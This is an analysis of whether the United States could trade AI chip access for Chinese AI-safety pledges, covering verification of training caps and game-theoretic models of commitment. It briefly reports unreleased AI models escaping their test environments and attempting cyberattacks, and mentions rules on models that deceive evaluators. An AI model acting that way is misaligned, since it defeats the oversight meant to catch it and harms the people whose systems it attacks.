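A trained model's weights are a file that the developer can copy, store anywhere and run on different chips. If Washington cut off the chips used to train the model, whether China had bought or rented them, the developer would still have it.

Ending access partway through a training run would not always prevent the model from being finished. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that frequent hardware failures do not force them to start again. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* uses hourly and three-hourly saving as examples. A Chinese company that had downloaded its latest checkpoint before a cloud provider closed its account could continue the training elsewhere, if it could find enough chips. If the only copies were on the provider's machines, the company would lose them along with the account.

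Later export controls cannot take back the many models China has already trained on American chips. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by the business intelligence vendor WireScreen, counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025. Only two were trained on Chinese chips, and the rest were trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese developers had imported, stockpiled or smuggled. In a larger count by AI Frontiers, nearly all the models also relied on American hardware.

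The Chinese military has already built models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, into its hospitals' systems, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

A cut-off still limits how widely the owner can use a model, since running it takes compute. Newer models also overtake it, often within months. But an old model can produce text to help train its successor, and a model that can help someone plan a cyberattack can still do so after a better one comes out.

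### From most to least recoverable

The ranking below is a judgement about how much of each concession's benefit would be gone three years after Washington reversed its policy. It assumes the world's compute keeps growing at about its present rate.

1. **Rented compute that the customer has not yet used.** Washington can have the provider end access, so nearly all of the remaining benefit disappears at once.
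2. **Chips sold outright.** China keeps them, but after three years their share of world compute would be about a twentieth of what it was at delivery.
3. **Trained models.** The weights cost almost nothing to keep. Newer models overtake them, and a shortage of chips limits how widely their owner can use them.
4. **Installed chipmaking equipment.** Refusing parts and servicing would reduce what it produces, but it could go on making chips for years.
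5. **Manufacturing know-how.** Washington has nothing to withhold that would remove it, and engineers can apply it to machines from other suppliers.

The order depends on the three-year horizon. If the decisive period came within the next year, finished chips could be the most damaging concession on the list, because they would be ready to use while a new production line might not have made anything yet.

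## What can be withdrawn: Chinese pledges and American licences

The second premise of the irreversibility argument is that China can withdraw a policy pledge with little loss. Beijing could drop any promise it made on AI, just as Washington could revoke any export licence. But Chinese pledges differ in how soon the United States would notice a breach and how much harm could follow before it reacted. The timings in this table are judgements.

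| Pledge | How Beijing could drop it | When Washington would notice | Harm before Washington could react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Act against it without saying so | Perhaps never | Depends on the subject |
| Incident notification | Stay silent after an accident | When the accident shows up some other way | Lost days or weeks of warning |
| Rules on model release | Change them, waive them or stop enforcing them | The same day, if a company publishes weights | Permanent, because users keep their copies |
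| Cap on training | Renounce it, or train in secret | At once if open, perhaps never if secret | One or more finished models |
| Inspections of data centres | Refuse entry | Within days | Whatever China can train in the meantime |

### Statements and incident calls

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. FOX Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former White House adviser on AI, cited this as a success in May 2026. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so a breach could go unnoticed for years. Both governments probably kept the pledge, because neither wants a machine to make that decision.

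The United States proposed an incident alert system at the New York talks in September 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China could abandon the system without renouncing it, by not reporting incidents. The United States would then learn of an accident only if it had effects outside China, such as an AI agent attacking foreign computers.

Beijing has suspended communication channels with Washington before. In August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues, citing a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. The two sides did not agree to restore them until November 2023. Beijing could likewise suspend an AI hotline during a political crisis, when both sides would most need it.

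### Rules on releasing models

China already has binding rules on generative AI, but they may not cover the publication of weights. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the rules apply to companies offering a service to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with regulators before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. Publishing weights for download may not clearly count as providing a service.

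China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 goes further by covering models that deceive their evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and by calling for developers to check safety during training. But Zhao points out that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to continued access.

A pledge on model weights would therefore probably need a new rule, which Chinese agencies could quickly write and later change. In 2023 they took about three months to finalise their draft rules on generative AI. The final version exempted research that developers do not offer to the public.

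If a company published the weights of its best model in breach of a pledge, Washington would know that day, but it could only make the next release less likely, for example by stopping chip shipments. A breach of a pledge to test models before release would be harder to detect. A company could run the tests badly or hide the results, and outsiders might not find out until the model caused trouble. If the company had kept the weights to itself, Washington could still press for a fix.

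### Caps on training

Beijing could openly renounce a cap on training, or let a developer break it in a secret data centre. To catch the breach, other governments would have to know where the chips are.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. By the researchers' figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model.

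The chip tracking has three parts:

- **Existing chips.** Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for them using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
- **New chips.** Members would follow these from the factory, which is practical because few companies make advanced chips.
- **Chips in use.** Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities and would check whether owners were training new models or running existing ones.

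The limit of 16 would make a secret training run slow. If each H100 sustained 10^15 calculations a second, about half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 calculations. But the MIRI researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 80 days.

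The researchers would not rely on voluntary declarations, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. They would also track old chips, even though new production will soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. For example, an H200 sold in 2026 will be a tiny part of the world's compute by 2029, but it will still be able to help train a prohibited model.

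### Can anyone verify a Chinese commitment?

In September 2026 Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear weapons and told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

He is wrong about a pledge on publishing weights, since anyone can check whether it is kept. Whether he is right about a cap on training depends on which chips are involved and how low the cap is.

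Inspectors could start work at declared data centres almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Checking what the chips are doing is harder, and the great majority of the methods the paper reviews still need years of research.

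One of the more practical methods limits how much data can enter and leave each group of, say, 128 chips. Answering users' questions requires little data to cross that boundary, while training a large model across many groups requires exchanging huge amounts. With the limit, a data centre could keep serving customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the company's code.

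Hidden data centres are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) think governments could control monitored sites, if necessary by cutting off the power, and could track newly made chips. But they expect the search for hidden sites to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

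At the speed assumed above, a site with 10,000 H100s would take the following times to reach different caps.

| Cap on one training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations (the MIRI draft) | about 28 hours |
| 10^25 | about 12 days |
| 10^26 | about 4 months |
| 10^27 | about 3 years |

Satellites would do little to enforce the MIRI cap, because a site they might miss could break it in little more than a day. They would be much more useful for enforcing a cap of 10^27, but even then several small sites could share the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, and that inspectors may therefore need to watch fairly small data centres.

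Sales records could fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. If Chinese firms hid 1% of these, they would have about 11,000 hidden chips, roughly enough for the smallest site that satellites can find.

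Records are also weakest for the chips that China makes itself. Foreign suppliers can report what they ship, but counting Huawei's output would require Beijing to admit inspectors to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, which Beijing would also have to accept. They assess only what is technically possible and set aside such questions of sovereignty. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support.

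So Sacks may have a better case on politics than on technology. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that he said China had "already rejected" slowing AI development and wrote on X that it was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". On 14 September China's Foreign Ministry had criticised American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Zhao thinks the ministry was responding to how Amodei framed his proposal, which also called for blocking chip sales to China, and was not taking a position on any particular mechanism.

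Other signals from China were mixed. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said the next day that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, the Associated Press reported. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said the United States should first show that safety rules worked on its own companies. These statements don't show whether Beijing would admit inspectors in exchange for chips, because nobody has publicly offered it that choice.

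### If China expelled inspectors

Inspections are the strongest pledge on the list because Beijing could not drop them quietly. But knowing about a breach is useful only if there is time to respond. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and did not test its first bomb until October 2006.

AI would probably allow much less time, because the chips would already be installed and running. A Chinese data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 calculations, a hundred times the MIRI cap, in about 12 days. Washington could stop chip shipments within that time, but the run would continue. The MIRI researchers accept that leaving existing chips in place would mean a short warning. They estimate that if countries scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

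Inspections would still tell Washington when to stop any deliveries that remained. If China cheated in secret, Washington might go on delivering for years.

### Two pledges in dispute

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations fabricated and said China had never taken part in or supported such theft.

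The United States took about three years to make its accusation formal. The two governments never agreed on the basic facts, and no neutral body existed to settle them.

The trade agreement of January 2020 was much easier to check. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought 58 percent of the total it had promised. The customs figures are public, so the argument was about why China fell short. China cited the pandemic and disrupted supply chains. In a 2025 policy paper it said that it had kept the agreement and that Washington had broken it, partly through export controls. The United States opened an investigation into China's compliance that October.

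The purchase agreement shows that, besides setting commitments that can be counted, a deal on chips would have to settle in advance what excuses a shortfall and whether new American export controls would release China from its promise.

### The American record

American export policy has also been unreliable. The table lists the main changes for Chinese buyers of AI chips since April 2025.

| Date | What Washington did |
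|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, which in effect blocked sales |
| July 2025 | Told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 |
| August 2025 | Arranged to take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Put the H200 policy into a formal rule |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips in data centres abroad |

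Washington made all these changes in about 19 months, and none of them punished China for breaking a promise on AI safety. The April block forced Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips, which it had designed to comply with earlier American limits and could no longer sell.

Licences are administrative decisions, so the next president could revoke them on taking office, much as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Trump has two years left in office, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Congress could also pass a law forbidding what the licences allow. In October 2025 the Senate approved a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but it was not in the final defence bill.

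A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Even a ratified treaty would not fully reassure Beijing, since Trump withdrew the United States from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

### Why Beijing distrusts American supply

Chinese officials openly say that Washington uses American technology against them. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries severely restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which relays a Washington Post report. He added that the Biden and Trump administrations had both restricted key chips, and that China had responded by developing its own.

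American officials have sometimes made the problem worse. When the United States moved to allow H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

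Beijing resisted the H200 too, restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology even though Chinese companies needed more compute, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

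Chinese companies weigh the risk of a cut-off differently from officials. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on rentals "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. A company that needs compute this year may accept the risk, while officials planning a domestic chip industry have more reason to worry about what happens in five years.

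### Safer for Washington, worth less to Beijing

Revocable access protects the United States because it can stop supplying China. For the same reason, it is worth less to China. Suppose that a deal would give China compute worth one unit a year for five years, and that each year there is a fixed chance *q* that Washington ends the supply for good. The expected total is then:

(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)^2 + (1 − *q*)^3 + (1 − *q*)^4 + (1 − *q*)^5

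A cut-off would also leave Chinese companies with the cost of moving their software and data centres to other chips. In the last column of the table, this cost is assumed to equal two years of supply.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected supply over five years | Value after switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Beijing might turn down good chips. At a 20 percent yearly risk, the offer loses almost three-quarters of its value. At 40 percent, China would do better to refuse it and keep building its own chips. Switching costs would be lower for companies that already used both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so the risk would deter them less.

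The risk of a cut-off matters most when China cannot control it. If Washington cut off chip supplies only when China broke its promise, Beijing could preserve the deal's full value by keeping its promise. But if Congress or a new president might end the supply anyway, keeping the promise would protect China much less, and the threat of a cut-off would give Beijing less reason to keep its word.

### What relief China has asked for

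At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Chinese officials sought a general rollback of the chip controls. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing also wanted an end to the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Washington suspended the rule for a year that November.

China's public requests in 2026 have been more defensive. In November, before the rule on rentals came out, Chinese officials warned that further chip limits would disrupt global supply chains. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed "to stop this spiral of additional export controls". An American promise to add no new controls would be a much smaller concession than selling more chips, and Washington could withdraw it as easily as Beijing could withdraw a pledge.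 The two governments already make short commitments of this kind, such as their trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The request for high-bandwidth memory fits Beijing's distrust of American supply. Huawei needs this memory for its own AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it at the leading edge. China could stockpile the memory and build it into Chinese chips, which would keep working after a cut-off and would not tie developers to Nvidia's software. Washington would find this concession harder to undo than access to rented compute.

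## Why an irreversible concession makes a bargain hard to keep

Selling China high-bandwidth memory would also make it easier for Beijing to break its side of the bargain, because Huawei could make more AI chips and a cut-off would then hurt China less. Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. They developed much of the theory to explain wars, so it needs some adapting before it applies to chips.

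### Why rivals turn down bargains that would suit them both

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two separate reasons why states still fight. First, states hide their strength or their willingness to fight, and their rivals guess wrong. Second, even when nobody hides anything, a state may refuse a good offer because it expects its rival to demand better terms later, and no higher authority can hold the rival to the deal.

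In his model, two states divide something worth 1 each year. One state makes a demand every year, and the other either accepts it or fights a war whose winner keeps everything for good. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so receiving 1 a year forever is worth 10 today.

Suppose two states are evenly matched this year, but one is declining relative to the other. They dispute a prize that yields 1 a year, and each year's payoff is valued 10 percent less than the one before, so the whole prize is worth 10. War would cost the declining state 1, so an even chance of winning makes fighting now worth 4 to it. If its rival's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent next year, the rival will then demand 90 percent of the prize every year, and the declining state will accept because war would leave it no better off.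 Even if the rival gave up everything this year, peace would be worth only 1.9 to the declining state, with 1 coming from this year and 0.9 from all later years. So the declining state fights. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 55 percent, peace could be worth 4.15 and the two would settle.

The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't think the rival is wicked or expect an attack. Fearon adds that a rising state may want to give away or limit its new strength, because that could be the only way to make its restraint believable.

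In a chip trade, the United States would be in the position of the declining state, and refusing the trade would correspond to going to war.

### When the concession itself shifts the balance

In the first model, the rival grows stronger for reasons outside the bargain. Fearon's 1996 draft paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models the case where the concession itself makes the rival stronger. Two states bargain over territory, and the more a state holds now, the better its chances in a later war.

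Fearon proves that two states will not go to war over territory, even though each loss leads to others, if both know each other's strength, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and military power changes smoothly with territory. Instead, one state takes the other's land in a series of slices, each too small to be worth fighting over.

Under the simplest assumption, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the numbers above imply that the demanding state takes 1 percent of the territory a year. If territory had no effect on power, it would take 10 percent at once and then stop. The other state therefore resists much harder when its future strength is at stake, but it has still lost 10 percent after ten years, and the losses continue until it has nothing left. The losses stop earlier, at a stable balance, if extra territory adds little to military strength when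 the two sides are roughly equal.

The result holds only if no single concession causes a sudden jump in power. If one strip of land contains a mountain pass that makes its owner far stronger, the state that holds it may fight to keep it, because the rival could not credibly promise to demand nothing more.

Finished chips probably resemble the slices, because each shipment adds to China's compute without helping it make more chips. A set of machines that let China make advanced chips without foreign help would be closer to the mountain pass.

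Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind both of Fearon's models. Peaceful bargaining breaks down when one side's power would grow in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides together save by not fighting. In his version of the first model, if war would destroy 20 percent of the prize and the states care enough about the future, they fight when the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Powell also notes that in Fearon's territory model a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough.

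The alternative to a chip deal is the present export controls, which harm both countries far less than a war would. A chip deal therefore yields a smaller surplus than a deal that averts a war, so by Powell's condition a smaller shift in power would be enough to prevent it.

### Dividing the bargain into small steps

One remedy is to carry out a bargain a little at a time. *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, a 2002 paper by the economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas, analyses this for concessions that can't be reversed. In its model, two players each choose a level of cooperation every period and can never lower it afterwards. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. Disarmament is one of the paper's examples, since a country may find it very hard to rebuild complex weapons it has destroyed.

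If cooperation cannot be undone, a player can punish a cheat only by refusing to cooperate further. The two players therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold. Cooperation has to keep rising towards a limit without ever reaching it. Lockwood and Thomas credit the basic insight to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the economist Thomas Schelling.

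How far cooperation can go depends on the payoffs. When costs and benefits are both proportional to the level of cooperation, the players can approach the best possible level, but only if the discount factor is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. If it isn't, they never cooperate at all. With a cost of 5, a benefit of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the fastest path that neither would abandon is this:

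| Period | Level of cooperation, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 95% |

If the gains from further cooperation shrink near the best level, the players stop short of that level however patient they are. The last steps bring almost no benefit, but the temptation to skip them is as strong as before. In one of the paper's examples, with a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation starts at 0.4 and climbs towards 0.8, although both players would be better off at 1.

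Lockwood and Thomas assume that the two players are alike, which they acknowledge is restrictive, and that neither can undo its cooperation. The second assumption would be wrong for a chip trade, where Washington could not take back its chips but Beijing could take back its pledge. In their model, irreversibility has the advantage of stopping a cheat from undoing its past cooperation. The United States would lose the power to punish without gaining that protection.

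They also report that if players can take back a small part of their cooperation, cheating becomes more profitable, but the threat of punishment also becomes more severe, and the second effect is larger. Some reversibility therefore supports more cooperation, which is a point in favour of selling access that the United States can end.

### A model of chips for a pledge

A model of the chip trade should have only one side making deliveries. Each year the United States supplies access worth *x* to China's government, which then decides whether to keep its pledge for that year at a cost of *c*. If China breaks the pledge, the United States notices and supplies nothing more. The discount factor is *d*, and the arrangement has no end date.

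A China that keeps its word gains *x* − *c* every year, which is worth (*x* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*) today. If it breaks its word, it gains *x* once. Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

(*x* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ *x*

which simplifies to

*c* ≤ *d* × *x*

With *x* = 10, *c* = 5 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 and the pledge holds. Keeping it is worth 50 to China, and breaking it is worth 10.

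Now suppose the United States delivers everything at the start. A single delivery worth 100 has the same value today as 10 a year forever. But once it arrives, China has the 100 whatever it does next, so it would gain nothing by keeping the pledge and would lose 5 a year, or 50 in today's terms. China would break the pledge even if the yearly loss were tiny.

The United States could deliver the chips unevenly, with as much as half of the total value in the first year. The remaining half would be worth 50, just enough to offset what China gives up by keeping its pledge. If the United States delivered more than half in the first year, China would do better to keep what it had received and break the pledge.

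### A known last delivery

Delivery schedules usually have an end, which makes the bargain hard to keep. In a deal with three yearly deliveries, China has nothing more to gain after the third and stops keeping its pledge. The United States can foresee this, so it does not send the third delivery. The second delivery then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules it out, and then the first. The bargain fails even though both sides would have gained from carrying it out.

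Lockwood and Thomas describe the same unravelling in a game where two people contribute to a shared project over a fixed number of periods and get no bonus for finishing it.

The argument holds only if both governments know the final date and expect each other to reason backward from it. An uncertain end is much less damaging. If after every delivery there is a probability *r* that another will follow, China keeps its pledge when *c* is at most *d* × *r* × *x*. In the example, *r* has to be at least 56 percent. A three-year deal could therefore work if both governments were still fairly confident after the third delivery that they would renew it.

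### Why obsolescence helps

A buyer whose chips lose value has to keep buying replacements. For example, the United States could sell China enough chips in the first year to provide compute worth 10 a year, and then sell only the replacements needed to maintain that level. If China broke its pledge, it would keep the chips it had, but their value would decline.

The table compares what China would lose through a breach with the 50 that it would save. All the figures are in today's terms.

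| Yearly loss of the chips' value | China's loss from breaking the pledge | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No |
| 5% | 31 | No |
| 11% | about 50 | Only just |
| 63% | 85 | Yes |

Chips sold to China currently lose roughly 63 percent of their share of the world's compute each year. By that measure, the United States would have plenty to withhold even if it sold chips outright.

But China may want compute for a task that does not depend on its share of the world total, such as training a particular military model or running a surveillance system. In that case only chip failures matter, and if 5 percent of the chips fail each year, the pledge does not hold. Obsolescence therefore protects the seller much less when the buyer has a fixed task in mind than when it wants to keep pace with its rivals.

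### When the buyer can make its own

So far China has had no other source of chips. If it can meet a share *s* of its needs by itself, American access is worth only (1 − *s*) × *x*, because that is all it would lose in a cut-off. The pledge then holds when

*c* ≤ *d* × (1 − *s*) × *x*

With the same numbers, 5 must be no more than 9 × (1 − *s*), so *s* can be at most about 44 percent. The next table shows the most costly pledge China would keep at different levels of self-supply.

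| China's self-supply (*s*) | Value of a year's American access | Highest yearly cost at which China keeps its pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 |
| 20% | 8 | 7.2 |
| 44% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 60% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.8 |

Nobody has measured *s*, which here means the share of the benefit to the Chinese government, not the share of chips. Rhodium Group's estimates of what China would lose by 2030 under strict American enforcement correspond loosely to an *s* of 30 percent if Chinese factories do badly and 60 percent if they do well. The 44 percent threshold lies between them, but it comes from invented values of *x* and *c*, and a more burdensome pledge would lower it.

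Selling chipmaking equipment raises *s*, and so does supplying spare parts, training for engineers or high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's chips. By providing any of these, the United States would reduce China's reason to keep the pledge it made in return. Finished chips also raise *s* for a while, since a buyer can use its stockpile, but the effect fades unless the buyer makes more chips.

The damage can start well before *s* reaches the threshold. Suppose *s* is 20 percent today and rises by 5 points a year through China's own efforts. It would pass the 44 percent threshold in about five years, or in under three if American equipment doubled the pace. If both governments could foresee the year, that year would act as a known last delivery, and the bargain would unravel backward from it.

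They could avoid this by shrinking the pledge as *s* rose, so that China never gave up more than access was worth. The deal would then survive, but China would promise a little less at each renewal, much like Fearon's slices. This may be the more realistic danger, because governments often prefer weakening an agreement to ending it.

China could also hold *s* down by agreeing not to build certain factories, in line with Fearon's point about rising states that limit their own strength, but its current policy is the opposite.

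### Giving the buyer something else to lose

China could lose more than future deliveries if it broke the agreement. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied long-term contracts between firms, wrote about hostages in trade, which are assets that a party would lose if it broke an agreement. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he observes that credible commitments and credible threats both arise mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment. He distinguishes commitments, in which both parties act to protect their relationship, from threats, in which one party acts alone to gain an advantage.

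So an irreversible step can strengthen a bargain if the party tempted to break it is the one that took the step. In the model, a hostage worth *h* to China, which it loses through a breach, changes the condition to

*c* ≤ *d* × (1 − *s*) × *x* + (1 − *d*) × *h*

A single delivery of 100 would then be enough to secure the pledge if China stood to lose a hostage worth at least 50.

Dependence on Nvidia's software is a kind of hostage. If switching to other chips would be as bad for China as losing two years of access, *h* is 20, and the highest workable *s* rises from 44 to about 67 percent. This dependence would make China's promise more believable, but it also makes the deal less attractive for China to enter.

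### What the model leaves out

**Imperfect detection.** The model assumes that the United States notices every breach before the next delivery. With a cap on training or a duty to report accidents, it might not. If China can go on cheating and receiving chips until somebody catches it, and the chance of that is *m* each year, the condition becomes

*c* ≤ (1 − *s*) × *x* × (*d* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *d* + *d* × *m*)

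When China has no chip supply of its own, *m* need only be about 11 percent, because cheating risks the permanent loss of access. The stronger China's own chip industry is, the less it loses by being cut off, so the better inspections need to be. The formula also assumes that the United States never mistakes honest behaviour for cheating, an error that would end a bargain China was keeping.

The United States might also break the deal. It would have little reason to do so if China's side were a pledge kept year by year, because the pledge would lapse as soon as the chips stopped. But if China had already scrapped hardware or shown inspectors where its data centres were, the United States could cut off supply and keep those benefits. A new president or Congress might also end the deal for unrelated reasons, and that risk gives China less reason to comply.

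The table shows how these changes, taken one at a time, move the 44 percent threshold.

| Change to the example | Pledge holds while *s* is at most |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| The pledge costs China 7 a year instead of 5 | 22% |
| A 50% chance each year of catching a breach | 39% |
| A 20% chance each year of catching a breach | 22% |
| A 20% chance each year that Washington ends supply anyway | 31% |
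| A 40% chance each year that Washington ends supply anyway | 7% |

A risk of American withdrawal does about as much harm as poor inspections, and better monitoring of China would do nothing about it.

**Security stakes.** The model measures everything on one scale, as if a government could weigh a year of chip access against a lead in military AI. Breaking the pledge might bring China a large one-off gain, for example if a secret training run produced a much more capable AI system. In the basic example, with no Chinese supply, China would do better to break the pledge if that gain were worth more than 40, the value of four years of access. Neither government could reliably estimate the gain, and Beijing might believe it was worth far more than that.

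Repeated dealings may then offer no protection. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, however long they might otherwise live side by side, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

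The model also covers only China's incentives, so it can show that China would probably keep a promise but not that Washington should take the risk.

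## Sequencing and phased relaxation

If Washington decided to try a trade despite these doubts, the two governments would have to agree on when each side delivers what it promised. The order determines how much each side has already handed over if the other walks away, though no order would let Washington recall chips it had already delivered.

### Who goes first

In a pledge-first deal, China would act before the United States shipped any chips. It might ban the publication of powerful models' weights, or give inspectors a list of its large data centres. In a delivery-first deal, the United States would ship chips or allow rentals, then wait for China to act. In a simultaneous deal, both would act on the same day, usually in small steps.

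| Order | What the United States risks | What China risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge first | Paying later for a promise that cost China little | Washington keeps what it learned and never delivers |
| Simultaneous steps | One step's worth of chips | One step's worth of restraint |
| Delivery first | Everything it has delivered | Only the loss of later deliveries |

Having China pledge first protects the United States less than it seems to. China can pass a rule quickly, but the United States wants it to follow the rule for years, mostly after the chips arrive. Going first shows only that China can take the step and will accept the disadvantages for a while. Simultaneous steps have a similar flaw, because a chip sale is complete on delivery, while a cap on training requires continued compliance. The two sides' concessions match properly only when both sides deliver them over time, as when China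 rents compute in return for maintaining a cap.

China would take a real risk by going first. Washington changed its chip policy often in 2025 and 2026, so Beijing would probably want something in return at each stage.

The easiest first steps require no chip concessions. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested that the September 2026 dialogue start with an "AI red phone", a shared definition of which threats would justify slowing down, and a working group on testing. But China's agreement to these steps would be weak evidence that it would later accept a cap on training. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing is far less likely to agree to limits on its AI development than it was to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

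### Salib's proposal: threaten to throttle trade

In Lawfare on 6 October 2026, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a deal that would not require the United States to deliver any chips. They start from recent calls by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow frontier AI development. The calls came after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

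Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to give Beijing a reason to accept a mutual deal. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent had ruled out a pause on 8 September on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause". Goldstein and Salib treat China's refusal as something American pressure could change.

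The worry about second place has some basis. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that a paused leader stays ahead longer than its initial lead would suggest. The follower catches up partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

The throttling threat has an advantage over a chip sale because trade continues month by month and Washington would transfer nothing irreversible. Washington could use the threat to get a signature and again to punish a breach, and with no final delivery, the threat would not lose its force.

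Whether the threat would work depends on how seriously Beijing took it. Suppose China would lose 10 units from pacing and 30 from a throttling of trade. It would then do better to sign if it put the chance of Washington following through above one in three. Chinese retaliation lowers that chance. In 2025, China's limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, helped push Washington to back down in the trade war.

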